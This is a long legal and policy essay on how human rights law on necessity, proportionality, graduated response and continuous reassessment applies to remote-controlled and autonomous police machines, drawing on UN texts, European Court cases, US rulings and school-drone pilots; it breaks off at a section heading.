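# Graduated response and de-escalation duties for autonomous systems in policing

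## The law on police force and the machines that could apply it

Police in every country have the power to use force, and human rights law limits it. An officer may use force only when no lesser means would achieve a lawful aim in that case at that moment (necessity), and the harm risked must not exceed what the threat justifies (proportionality). Three practical duties follow from these requirements. The officer must choose the least harmful option likely to work, which may be waiting or talking (graduated response), and must keep checking throughout the encounter whether the grounds for force still hold (continuous reassessment). The officer should also act to lower the risk of violence, so that the encounter ends with less force or none (de-escalation).

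These duties were developed for human officers. A robot can now carry an explosive or a canister of pepper spray to a suspect, and engineers can train its behaviour from data instead of programming each step. A machine that chose when to use force and against whom would be doing an officer's job, and it is far from obvious that it could do so lawfully. The stakes are high even without machines. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, cited an estimate in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014) that police killed 21,000 people worldwide in 2011, about one violent death in 25.

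### Policing and the law of hostilities

Two bodies of international law deal with killing by agents of a state. The law of hostilities covers fighting in an armed conflict. It allows a soldier to attack an enemy fighter, even one who is asleep, because of that person's status as a fighter, unless the fighter has surrendered or is otherwise out of action. Its proportionality rule weighs expected harm to civilians against military advantage and does not count the fighter's own life. Human rights law, which governs law enforcement, starts from the suspect's right to life. Under it, the use of lethal force depends on the danger the suspect poses at that moment, and the suspect's life counts along with everyone else's.

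Heyns counts soldiers as law enforcement officials whenever they exercise police powers such as arrest, so the law that applies does not depend on the uniform. Even when there is a war somewhere in the country, not every shooting falls under the law of war.

Soldiers running a checkpoint on a country road during an insurgency may have ten seconds to respond to a car that does not slow down, with no idea who is driving. If the driver is an insurgent steering a bomb at the post, the rules on hostilities let the soldiers fire. If the driver is a smuggler, is drunk, or missed the sign in the dark, the soldiers are doing police work. They must then give a warning and a chance to stop if time allows, and they may shoot only if the car itself threatens someone's life. Anyone who put a machine at that post would have to choose in advance which set of rules it followed, or trust it to tell the two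 cases apart.

States have already faced this ambiguity with armed drones. Heyns wrote that some strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia may have complied with the law of hostilities, but that others may have taken place outside any armed conflict and so "almost certainly" failed the stricter test of human rights law.

### The instruments, and which of them bind

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds the more than 170 states that have ratified it, protects every human being's right to life and forbids arbitrary killing. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force only where "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to quell a riot or insurrection. In *McCann and Others v the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces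 the Convention, found a violation in the way the authorities had organised an operation, but not in the soldiers' decision to fire.

The right to life is also customary international law, so it binds states that have signed neither treaty. The United States is a party to the Covenant but not to the European Convention, and it ratified the Covenant with a declaration that American courts cannot apply the main articles directly. Someone injured by an American police robot would therefore sue under the US Constitution and domestic statutes. This matters because nearly all the machines described below are American.

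Most of the detailed rules on police force are in texts that are not legally binding by themselves. The Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1979, allows officers to use force only when strictly necessary and to the extent that their duty requires. A UN crime congress in Havana adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms in 1990. The principles set conditions for using firearms and call for governments to equip police with a range of means, so that officers have options between a verbal warning and a gun.

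Lawyers call such texts soft law, though their legal weight varies. Heyns described both texts as widely accepted statements of what the law is. He reported that Australia modelled its national guidelines on the Basic Principles and that Brazil did the same in 2011. In 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered the Dominican Republic to write the international standards on police force into its own law. Heyns also reviewed the legislation of 146 countries and found that much of it fell short of those standards. Some of the laws required neither necessity nor proportionality, and some allowed police to shoot in defence of property. A machine built to comply with such a law could therefore break international law while working as designed.

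In the same report, Heyns asked for an up-to-date UN interpretation of the right to life and international guidelines on less-lethal weapons. The Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, later provided the interpretation. It publishes such interpretations as General Comments, which do not bind states, though courts and governments give them weight. Two General Comments deal with autonomous weapons.

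General Comment 36 (2018), on the right to life, says that autonomous weapon systems "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is responsible for their use. It says states should not develop such systems or put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with Article 6 and other relevant international law. This condition allows for a lawful autonomous weapon but puts the burden of proof on the state that wants one.

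General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly, contains an absolute but much narrower ban. Police must never use fully autonomous weapons systems for law enforcement at assemblies if, once deployed, the systems can use lethal force against people there without meaningful human intervention.

Together, the two comments leave a large gap. A self-directing machine with a gun is banned at a demonstration, but at a hostage siege it falls under the conditional test of General Comment 36. The flat ban does not clearly cover a self-directing drone with pepper spray, even at a demonstration, because the drone is not designed to be lethal. Its use has to be judged under general rules on necessity and proportionality.

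In 2020, the UN human rights office published the guidelines that Heyns had wanted, as the *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement*. Less-lethal weapons are designed to be less likely to kill than firearms. The guidance is not binding either. It covers design, testing, purchase and training, then discusses individual weapons, including batons, chemical irritants, electric-shock devices, projectiles and water cannon. Those chapters matter for machines as much as for officers, because an irritant affects a person's lungs the same way whether an officer or a drone releases it.

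### Remote control, human authorisation and autonomy

News reports use "police robot" for machines ranging from bomb-disposal carts to armed robots from science fiction. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), an academic survey of the market, describes a wide range of machines, including aerial drones and submersibles, that vary in how far they can complete a task without human intervention. For the law on force, that variation matters most in the decision to use force against a particular person.

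A police drone with pepper spray could be used against a man holding a knife in a corridor under three forms of control. Under remote control, a pilot watches the man through the drone's camera, steers towards him and presses the button to spray. Under human authorisation, the drone may find, follow and aim at the man by itself, but a person must approve each discharge. An autonomous system, once activated by a person, selects when and against whom to apply force without anyone approving each use. Heyns made the same distinction between the armed drones of 2014, whose operators on the ground chose the target and the moment, and autonomous weapons, which would engage targets after activation "without further human intervention".

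A machine can be autonomous in some respects but not others. Many drones hold their position and avoid walls by themselves while a person controls everything that could hurt anyone. Such drones are not autonomous systems in the sense used here.

Autonomy is also separate from learning. A tripwire that fires a gun is autonomous but has learned nothing. A learned policy is a rule that maps what a machine senses to what it does next. Developers choose the example data, or the rewards for trial and error, and training produces the rule. An engineer can point to the line in a hand-written program that stops the spray when the man drops the knife, but a learned policy may have no such line, so its developers find out whether the machine stops by testing it. The hard case for the law of police force is a learned policy that controls force with no person approving each use.

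### Dallas, San Francisco and the school drones

The police machines that have used or come closest to using force in the United States are far from having that combination. In July 2016, Dallas police were in a standoff with a sniper who had killed five officers and injured nine other people. They sent in a robot carrying explosives and detonated them. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports that this was the first time police had killed a suspect with a robot. People controlled the robot and set off the charge, so legally the robot was a way of delivering a weapon.

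Much of the law on police shootings concerns officers who fire to save themselves. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, points out that a robot has no life to fear for, which removes one of the usual grounds for force. A distant operator can still use force to defend bystanders or officers near the robot, as in Dallas, but must justify it by the danger to them.

Six years later San Francisco tried to write a rule for such cases. A new California law required police departments to list their military-grade equipment and get public approval for its use. In late November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use remote-controlled robots armed with explosives in extreme situations where lives were at stake and no alternative was available. On paper, the rule fairly closely matched the international standard for lethal force. Critics objected less to its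 wording than to where it would lead. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warned of mission creep, in which police come to use equipment meant for extreme cases in everyday ones. After a public outcry the supervisors reversed themselves and banned lethal force by robot, making San Francisco the first city to do so, according to EFF.

These two episodes may not indicate a wider trend. When Har and Lauer reported the first vote, only San Francisco and Oakland had publicly discussed robots under the California law. The criminologist Michael White told them that companies often show deadlier equipment at trade fairs, and departments then decline to buy it.

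Drones with less-lethal weapons have since appeared in American schools. Campus Guardian Angel, a private startup in Austin, Texas, keeps small drones in boxes on school walls. When a member of staff sees an attacker and presses an alert button, pilots in the company's control room launch the drones and use on-board cameras and maps of the building to fly them to the attacker, with a target time of 15 seconds. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia high schools to test 'less-lethal' drones to confront active shooters* describes a drone that can escalate from making noise to releasing pepper spray to ramming the person. The Texas Tribune's *Photos* gives an indoor speed of up to 50 miles an hour and shows a drone hitting a boxing dummy. The company calls its devices non-lethal, but "less-lethal" is the safer term for an object that hits someone at that speed, and Heyns had warned in 2014 that less-lethal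 weapons sometimes kill.

Florida and Georgia both paid for pilots, but only Florida's has clearly begun. The Florida Department of Education's *Guardian Angel Drone Pilot Program Launches in Three Florida School Districts* (2025) lists the districts as Broward, Leon and Volusia counties. The company first expected to go live by the end of March 2026 but missed that date. Deltona High School, in Volusia County, became the first campus to install the system, at the end of the 2025–26 school year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By mid-October, remote pilots could deploy the drones there, according to Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026). Deltona has 13 boxes of three drones each, covering a few busy places such as the cafeteria and the gym. A company employee said in WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* that the first deployment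 was never meant to protect the entire school. The other two Florida schools were due to have their drones fully installed by the autumn.

Georgia moved more slowly. The state named five high schools for a trial, and the company expected to have drones ready before classes began. The trial runs to June 2027, according to WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings*. One of the five schools, Forsyth Central, did not go ahead. A district spokesperson told WSB-TV that officials had discussed the drones but made no final decision to adopt them. The state had still not settled its list in late July.

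People fly these drones throughout. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) describes a crew that includes five pilots from competitive drone racing, along with emergency dispatchers and former SWAT officers. A second person is supposed to control the force, since only a sworn school district officer may authorise its use against a shooter (The Washington Times, 2025). That approval seems hard to fit into 15 seconds unless the officer is already watching the video. If the officer approves force in advance, against whoever the attacker turns out to be, nobody has authorised the specific use of force, and the pilot in Texas is making the decision.

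Nobody knows whether the drones would stop an attacker. Blad reported that as of May 2026 they had not been used in a real shooting, and that they cannot get through a closed door. EFF objects that the public demonstrations use stationary mannequins in controlled conditions, and that a gunman shooting at a small moving drone may hit people fleeing behind it.

### The UN talks and the American bills

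Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The latest round ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed to start negotiating a rulebook. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a text. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening this one.

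A stronger outcome would probably have done little for policing, because the convention applies to armed conflict and its amended first article excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. States could choose to give a new protocol a wider scope. Heyns foresaw the problem in 2014, when he urged the UN Human Rights Council to keep autonomous weapons on its own agenda and not leave them to disarmament bodies alone.

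Most American proposals, by contrast, restrict robots that carry weapons, largely regardless of whether a person is steering them. A New York City bill of March 2021, which Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended as a model, would have banned the city's police from using or threatening to use armed robots. The ACLU of Massachusetts and the robot maker Boston Dynamics backed a state bill against weaponised robots that would also have required police to get a warrant, except in emergencies, before a robot entered private property. The bill, which had exceptions for defence contractors and bomb squads, failed in the 2023–24 session. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reported that a New York State bill was aimed at civilians, while one in Montana would have covered local police too.

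Guariglia (2026) writes in EFF's *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. San Francisco's ban is a local exception, but it covers only deadly force, so it would allow a drone with pepper spray. EFF wants bans to cover sprays, rubber bullets, tasers and ramming as well. By contrast, the House Appropriations Committee said in May 2026 that schools should be able to spend certain federal safety grants on "American-made, non-lethal drone systems".

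## Necessity and graduated response

Whether an autonomous police machine could meet the condition in General Comment 36 depends largely on necessity and proportionality, the two tests that force must pass when it is used. The tests are distinct, and a machine built to apply only one of them would be unlawful, but lawyers often conflate them. The European Court of Human Rights did so in *Kakoulli v Turkey* (2005), where it explained "absolutely necessary" force as force that is "strictly proportionate in the circumstances".

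### Two tests

Whether force is necessary depends on the alternatives. Heyns divides necessity into three parts. The police must be unable to achieve their aim without potentially lethal force (qualitative necessity), they must use no more force than the aim requires (quantitative necessity), and the person must present an immediate threat (temporal necessity). By "immediate" he meant a matter of seconds, not hours. If a man says he will stab his neighbour tomorrow, the police may not shoot him tonight, because they have a day in which to arrest him.

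Proportionality compares the harm that force risks with the harm it prevents. Heyns described necessity as a ladder of force and proportionality as the limit on how high an officer may climb, even when no lesser force will work. Under that limit, only a danger to someone's life or limb can justify lethal force. The state bears the burden of showing that a killing was both necessary and proportionate.

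The usual example of force that passes one test and fails the other is a fleeing thief. He runs out of a shop with a laptop, the officer is too slow to catch him, and nobody knows his name. A bullet may be the only thing that will stop him, so shooting is necessary to make the arrest. It is also plainly disproportionate, because a life is worth more than a laptop, and the officer has to let him go. (The thief threatens nobody, so on Heyns's full definition the shot fails temporal necessity too. The example needs the narrower sense of the word, which is the one in many national laws.)

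Force can also be proportionate but unnecessary. For example, a man with a knife walks towards a nurse in a hospital corridor. He is threatening her life, so shooting him would be proportionate. But if she can step through a door and lock it, shooting him is unnecessary and therefore unlawful.

Heyns found laws that limit police to the force an arrest requires but don't require that force to be proportionate. Under such laws, police may shoot a thief if nothing less would stop him. *Police use of force*, by the lawyer Stuart Casey-Maslen, describes laws that authorise "as much force as is necessary" and leave the officer to judge how much that is. An engineer could easily leave out proportionality too, by training a machine to make arrests with as little force as possible. The machine would use the least force that stopped the thief, even when that meant shooting him.

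### What the Basic Principles require

The Basic Principles turn the two tests into instructions for officers. Principle 4 requires them to use non-violent means first, as far as possible, and allows force only when those means have failed or hold no promise of working. When force is unavoidable, Principle 5 requires officers to act with restraint, in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and their aim, and to minimise injury. Both principles cover all force, so they apply to a machine armed with pepper spray as well as one armed with a gun.

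Principle 2, on equipping police with a range of means, also covers defensive equipment. Heyns stressed that it goes further than necessity, because an officer must use a milder option if one is available, but the government must also make sure that one is. This matters especially for machines, which have only the options their designers gave them. An officer who carries only a gun can still talk, block a doorway or back away, while a sentry gun with no speaker can only fire or do nothing.

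Defensive equipment changes how much force is necessary. An officer behind a shield can wait out an attack that would otherwise require a shot. When a machine takes the officer's place, force is no longer needed to protect the officer, who is not there to be harmed.

Principle 9 allows officers to use firearms against people only to meet an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when that is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. Heyns would treat every use of a firearm against a person as potentially lethal, so programming a machine to aim at the legs would not exempt it from the rule.

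Before firing, officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to respond (Principle 10). They may skip the warning if giving it would put them at undue risk, create a risk of death or serious harm to others, or be clearly inappropriate or pointless. A warning can help the person avoid being shot only if they can hear it, understand it and act on it.

### Force against a particular person

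Under human rights law, unlike the law of hostilities, a person is never a lawful target merely for belonging to a category. In *Defending the Boundary*, Maya Brehm (2017) calls this a duty to "individuate" force and uses it as the basis for the most developed argument against autonomous weapons in policing.

She reasons that everyone has a right to life, including people who have done something wrong. A state therefore cannot decide in advance that its agents may shoot anyone in a given class, such as prisoners escaping from a high-security jail. Someone has to judge, at the time, that the particular person is about to kill or seriously injure somebody. Circumstances change too quickly and in too many ways for anyone to make that judgement beforehand, and a machine following preset targeting rules makes no individual assessment at all. She concludes that human beings must be constantly and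 personally engaged in each use of force.

Brehm finds a similar idea even in the law on prisoners of war. Some camps mark a "death line" that prisoners must not cross. The standard commentary on the Third Geneva Convention says guards may not fire automatically at a prisoner who crosses it.

Her argument rests largely on judgments of the European Court, which strongly support the duty to individuate but give much less support to the conclusion that only a human can carry it out.

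#### The East German border

*Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v Germany* (2001) concerned the border between the two German states. East Germany had laid anti-personnel mines along it and installed what officials called automatic-fire systems. According to Brehm, these were fragmentation mines on the fence, set off by tripwires, though many people took them for robot guns. The border guards had orders to arrest or "annihilate" anyone who tried to cross.

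After reunification, German courts convicted three former East German leaders over the deaths of people aged 18 to 28 who had tried to escape between 1971 and 1989, often with little more than a ladder. The leaders complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their actions had not been crimes under the law of the time. The Court disagreed, holding that the mines and automatic devices, with their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", and the categorical orders to border guards had flagrantly infringed rights in East Germany's own constitution and had also breached its international obligations.

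That phrase is only weak authority against automatic weapons. The leaders' complaint was about retroactive punishment. The border regime also had no lawful aim, since it existed to stop almost an entire population from leaving, and the people who died were unarmed and threatened nobody. Brehm reads the Court as objecting to the categorical practice as a whole, not to automation alone. The dates support her reading. East Germany stopped using the mines and automatic devices in about 1984, but the guards' orders stayed the same until 1989, and a guard who followed them exactly was applying much the same rule as the tripwire. The judgment does not settle whether a state could lawfully use an automatic device that was not indiscriminate for a lawful purpose.

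The former head of the border troops also argued before the UN Human Rights Committee that the mines lay in military zones behind high fences and warning signs, and that everyone knew the danger. Brehm notes that this closely resembles the case people now make for sentry guns. The Committee decided the complaint on other grounds and did not address this argument.

#### The minefield in the pasture

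The European Court came closer to answering this question in *Paşa and Erkan Erol v Turkey* (2006). The authorities had buried mines near a village to protect the local gendarmerie. They surrounded the field with two rows of waist-high barbed wire, put up a warning sign every 20 metres, and told the villagers about the danger in writing and then in person. But the field was also the village pasture, and nine-year-old Erkan Erol lost a leg after following some sheep through the wire.

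The Court found unanimously that Turkey had violated his right to life. The authorities had mined land where young children grazed animals every day, and had spaced the wire too widely to keep a child out. The Court did not object to the mines as such. As Brehm reads the case, anyone heavy enough to set off a mine is a target, so the state must keep out anyone who might trigger it and whom it has no right to kill.

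It is uncertain how good the fence must be. Ten years later, in *Sarıhan v Turkey*, the Court considered another minefield near a village, where a 12-year-old shepherd had been playing with a mine when it exploded. This field also had barbed wire and signs, and the villagers had been warned regularly. Two soldiers kept watch but could not see all of it. The Court found no violation, by five votes to two. The majority thought a boy of 12 could understand the danger, and that no precautions could give complete protection when people behave unpredictably. Strasbourg Observers' *Trivializing anti-personnel mines and ignoring childness* (2017), a commentary on the judgment, objected that children everywhere climb through barbed wire, and pointed out that a 13-year-old had been seriously injured in the same minefield three years after the first accident.

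Neither case involved a weapon that could distinguish a shepherd from an attacker. Such a weapon would endanger fewer people, so under the reasoning in *Paşa* the state might need less fencing.

#### The man collecting snails

In *Kakoulli* the soldiers could see whom they were shooting. Petros Kakoulli, a 58-year-old retired fireman, went out to collect snails one morning in October 1996 and crossed the ceasefire line into northern Cyprus, where a Turkish soldier shot him dead. His daughter's fiancé, watching from about 400 metres away, said Kakoulli had put down his bucket and raised his hands when the soldiers shouted at him. The soldier said Kakoulli had ignored warnings and tried to escape. A post-mortem found a garrotte and a bayonet in his boots. His family said Turkish forces had planted them.

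The European Court found that Turkey had violated Kakoulli's right to life, even if he had been carrying the disputed weapons and had not stopped promptly. He was a middle-aged man in civilian clothes, about 30 metres away, with no visible weapon that could hurt anyone at that distance. The soldier had admitted that he fired because he could not otherwise have caught Kakoulli. The fatal shot came several minutes after the first wounds, when the soldiers could have arrested him. Recent violence along the line did not give the soldiers "carte blanche" to use their guns.

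Brehm draws the same lesson from *Kallis and Androulla Panayi v Turkey*, which concerned a Greek Cypriot soldier who crossed the line to greet his counterpart on the other side. According to the judgment, as published on lagen.nu, a guard shouted at him to leave and two warning shots followed. From the two cases, Brehm concludes that the authorities must assess the individual case even when someone in a forbidden zone ignores a warning, seems to be armed or wears an enemy uniform.

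This sets a high standard for a machine that can tell people apart. It would have to recognise an imminent threat to a person, which depends on what someone is doing, how far away others are and what is likely to happen next. Distinguishing children from adults would have spared Erkan Erol, and distinguishing armed people from unarmed ones would be harder and more useful. Neither would be enough under *Kakoulli*, because a man with a bayonet in his boot is armed but no danger to a soldier 30 metres away.

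#### Who has to do the judging

In *Kakoulli*, the Court did not say whether a machine could make that assessment. It required law enforcement officials to have "the ability to assess all parameters" and to organise their actions so as to minimise the risk to life, but it was writing about soldiers and had no reason to consider machines. Brehm's conclusion that a person must be engaged every time therefore goes beyond the cases. Unlike a tripwire, which cannot take anyone's circumstances into account, a learned policy can respond to facts about a man, such as the position of his hands, his posture and his distance from other people.

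Brehm would answer that the machine's makers have still fixed the response in advance. This objection has some force, since they could not have foreseen every encounter. But police training also fixes responses in advance, and nobody objects to it for that reason. So the dispute is partly about how well a machine copes with situations its training left out, which people can test. Berkant Akkuş, in *Positive Human Rights Obligation of States* (2022), also concludes that autonomous weapons cannot meet states' duties to protect life in policing. But he concedes that a system would satisfy the duty to choose a suitable weapon if it could distinguish as a human would, for instance by shooting a terrorist about to detonate a bomb and harming nobody else.

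Brehm allows for one possible exception, which she takes from a later article by Heyns. In the example, a hostage-taker shows himself too briefly for a human sniper to react, and a machine that recognises his face fires. She thinks this might be lawful if people confined the machine to that place and moment, supervised it throughout and made sure that it could hit nobody else. Someone would already have approved force against that man, and the machine would determine only when to fire. In the terms used here, that is closer to human authorisation than to an autonomous system.

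### Graduated response and the ladder of force

Police trainers often teach force as a ladder that runs from an officer's presence and voice up through hands, spray and baton to the gun. No step is justified without a threat. When there is one, graduated response calls for the least harmful option likely to work, which may be on any step. A machine that always started at the bottom and moved up a step whenever the last one failed would be easy to program, but it would not always choose that option.

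The soldier in *Kakoulli* described something close to a graduated response. He said that he shouted, fired into the air, fired at the ground and then fired at Kakoulli's legs, and that he fired at Kakoulli twice more after he had stopped. The post-mortem photographs showed no leg wound; the bullets had struck the neck and trunk. Even on the soldier's account, the killing was unlawful because there was no imminent threat at any step. Some national laws have the same flaw. Heyns found that certain countries let police disperse a crowd by force as soon as it has ignored one warning, while others require two or three. More warnings are better, but the number of warnings does not establish whether the crowd is endangering anyone.

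A rule that force must always follow a spoken order would fail in a sudden knife attack. Suppose a man chatting to a shopkeeper pulls out a knife and lunges at her from two metres away. A machine that had to begin with an order would still be speaking when he reached her. Principle 4 does not require the order, because talking has no promise of working, and Principle 10 does not require a warning where giving one would endanger a life. An officer may use an electric-shock device immediately if it is likely to stop the man in time, or a gun if nothing else is. If he instead lunges at a police robot with no one nearby, he is threatening only equipment, and nobody may shoot him to protect it.

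Suppose that a deaf woman walks towards a police cordon and keeps walking when a loudspeaker orders her to stop. If the system follows a ladder of escalating force, each order she fails to hear brings her closer to being shot. Yet her failure to stop is very poor evidence of danger. Say that one in 1,000 people who approach the cordon is an attacker, that 90% of attackers keep walking after the order, and that 5% of everyone else does too, because they are deaf, drunk, confused or wearing headphones. Of 100,000 people, 90 attackers and 4,995 harmless people would keep walking, so someone who did would have less than a 2% chance of being an attacker. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar wherever attackers are rare and a fair number of harmless people miss the warning.

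A language barrier, like deafness, can keep a person from obeying an order. In *Kakoulli* one witness heard the soldiers shout an order in Turkish, and another heard Kakoulli ask a soldier whether he knew Greek. If someone does not react, a graduated response would be to try another way of reaching them, such as a light, a gesture or a second language, to send a person over, or to wait and see what they do.

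#### Sentry guns

Sentry guns are the closest existing machines to a system whose graduated responses end in the use of a weapon. Brehm discusses two of them, the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II. Supporters present the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea as the ideal place for them, arguing that no civilians live there and that anyone who enters is presumably a combatant. A Samsung engineer said of the zone in 2007, "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy". But North Korean defectors and at least one South Korean civilian have walked across, so the presumption can fail even there. At a border in peacetime, or around a prison or a power station, the rules on police force apply, and a presumption about everyone who crosses is not enough to justify force.

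Adding a spoken challenge would not fix this. The gun would detect someone, play an order to halt, wait a few seconds and fire if they kept coming. The wait would establish only that the person had not obeyed, and *Kakoulli* shows that disobedience at a forbidden line does not justify a shot.

The challenge is still useful because it gives an intruder the chance to turn back and gives the operators time to send someone to look, but it cannot make the shot lawful. Force might be justified if the gun's sensors showed a man aiming a rifle at people nearby, and by then a warning might be pointless. If they showed a man walking, the gun could not lawfully fire, however many challenges he ignored.

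Less harmful weapons make it easier to show that force is proportionate, but the force must still be necessary. Brehm cites a 2004 US Air Force article about a patrol robot called Scout, which confronted an intruder trying to get onto a flight line. When he refused orders from the robot's controller, Scout disabled him with pepper spray. Stopping an intruder at an airfield may well serve a lawful interest, and pepper spray is much easier to justify than a bullet. Somebody would still have to show that guards could not have stopped him with less force.

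### A formal version of the rule

The duty to choose the least harmful option can be written as a procedure. For each option, let *p* be the chance that it ends the threat in time and *h* the average harm it would do to the suspect and bystanders. The procedure also needs a minimum acceptable value of *p*, called *t*, and a limit *c* on the harm that the threat can justify.

1. Keep only the options for which *p* is at least *t*.
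2. Of these, choose the one with the lowest *h*.
3. Use it only if its *h* is no higher than *c*.

Steps 1 and 2 apply the requirement of necessity, and step 3 applies the requirement of proportionality. If the chosen option fails at step 3, the machine must not choose a more forceful one. It may try a milder option that is less likely to work, or it may have to let the person go.

The made-up numbers below measure harm in the earlier case of the man with the knife in the hospital corridor, on a scale where a death counts as 100.

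| Option | Chance of ending the threat (*p*) | Expected harm (*h*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and talk | 0.40 | 0 |
| Close a door between them | 0.75 | 1 |
| Electric-shock device | 0.85 | 6 |
| Firearm | 0.95 | 60 |

The man may be about to kill the nurse, so *c* is set at 100, which rules out none of the options. The machine's response to the same conduct then depends on *t*. If *t* is 0.7, the machine closes the door. If *t* is 0.8, closing the door no longer qualifies, and the procedure selects the electric-shock device. If *t* is 0.9, only the firearm qualifies, and the machine shoots him.

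The thief with the laptop shows what step 3 does. Only the firearm can still reach him, so it is the only option that passes step 1. But he has threatened only property, and if *c* for property is 5, a harm of 60 is far above it, so the machine does not fire and he escapes.

So far the procedure has treated each option as the machine's only attempt. If there is time for two attempts, the machine should also compare plans. Closing the door and then using the shock device if the man gets through has a 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.96 chance of success, provided that the door's failure does not make the device less likely to work. The plan passes even the 0.9 threshold, and its expected harm is 1 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.5, a small fraction of the harm from the firearm. A machine that considered only single actions would shoot a man it could probably have stopped with a door and a shock device. A machine following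 the two-step plan would also have to check between steps that he was still a threat.

Human rights law sets no numerical value for *t* or *c*. The Basic Principles refer to means that are "insufficient" or hold no promise of success, and officers apply those words without quantifying them. An engineer who writes the procedure as code has to choose the values. With a learned policy, the developers choose them indirectly when they decide how heavily to penalise a failed intervention compared with an injured suspect.

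Raising *t* from 0.8 to 0.9 in the corridor case replaces the shock device with the firearm. Over 100 such encounters, the threat would continue in about 5 cases instead of 15. The added harm to the men with knives would be equivalent to 54 deaths.

The designers could instead drop the threshold and have the machine choose the option with the lowest total expected harm to the nurse and the man. If every failure meant her death, the totals would be 60 for waiting, 26 for the door, 21 for the shock device and 65 for the firearm. The machine would use the shock device and rank the firearm last. To make it shoot, the designers would have to count harm to him at less than about a fifth of the same harm to her. The law does not set that weight either. Setting the weight or *t* means deciding how much risk a victim should bear to spare an attacker, and the manufacturer will make that decision if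 the police do not.

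## Continuous reassessment

The least harmful option likely to work can change from one moment to the next. If the man in the hospital corridor drops his knife, the electric-shock device that was the right choice a second earlier becomes unlawful to use. Police therefore have to watch for such changes and reduce or stop force in response.

### Where the duty comes from

The duty to reassess follows from the requirements of Article 6 of the Covenant and Article 2 of the European Convention, although neither binding text mentions it. If only a present threat can justify force, the justification ends when the threat ends, which is what Heyns meant by temporal necessity. The European Court applied this reasoning to the late fatal shot in *Kakoulli*.

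Non-binding texts are more explicit. The Human Rights Committee's General Comment 37 states that officers may use no more force once the need for it has passed, for instance because they have safely caught a violent person. Two models used in police training, neither of them law, apply the same idea. Under the National Decision Model, which British forces use, officers gather information, assess the threat, consider their powers, pick an option, act, review the result and then repeat the cycle. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American membership body for police chiefs, adapted this model for US departments and ended its version with an instruction to reassess.

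The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids American police from making unreasonable seizures. Under it, force is lawful if a reasonable officer on the scene would have thought it justified, which is a looser test than necessity. But American courts have had to judge shootings second by second, often with video, so their decisions are useful examples of what reassessment requires in practice.

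### Four tasks

An officer or machine that reassesses has to notice that something has changed, revise the judgement of how dangerous the person is, choose again from the available options, and stop or reduce force in time for the new choice to matter.

When an armed man drops his knife, a robot can fail at any step of reassessment. A trolley may block its camera as the knife falls. It may see the knife fall but still classify the man as an armed attacker. It may recognise that he is unarmed but have no gentler option than a shock device. Or it may complete every step correctly, but a quarter of a second after firing the device's darts. The duty to reassess also covers rising threats, because the man can pick the knife up again.

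Reassessment during an operation is separate from reviewing the plan beforehand and investigating afterwards, and only reassessment can spare the person in front of the robot. A manufacturer might prove that engineers approved every rule in advance and that the robot records everything for investigators. That would be useful, but it would not show that the robot reassesses.

### Barnes v Felix

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much of an encounter a court should look at when judging an officer's use of force. In April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls and told him to get out of the car. Barnes opened the door but turned the ignition back on, and as the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. He shouted twice at Barnes not to move and, two seconds after jumping on, fired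 the first of two shots into the car. He could not see inside because his head was above the roof. Barnes managed to stop the car before he died.

The lower courts looked only at those two seconds. Under their "moment-of-threat" rule, an officer who was in danger when he fired had acted lawfully, whatever had led up to it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule and held that the inquiry into all the circumstances "has no time limit". The moment of the shot will often matter most, but earlier events can make an ambiguous movement look threatening or innocent. They favoured the police in the Court's own example, *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014). Officers shot a driver whose car had almost come to a standstill, and the shooting was reasonable partly because he had just fled for five minutes at speeds that sometimes passed 100 miles an hour.

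A machine that decides from the latest image alone would be applying the moment-of-threat rule. It could not take into account, for example, that a man reaching into his jacket had just agreed to show his identity card.

The Court did not decide whether it counts against an officer if he created the danger himself, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto a moving car. Appeals courts were already divided, and when the case returned to the Fifth Circuit, the ruling in *Barnes v. Felix* (Higginbotham, 2025) listed courts on both sides. The Tenth Circuit asks whether an officer's reckless or deliberate conduct contributed to the need for force, while the Second and Fourth had treated such conduct as irrelevant. The question matters in practice for robots because a machine that corners a frightened man may provoke him to lunge and then use force against him.

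#### What courts have done with it

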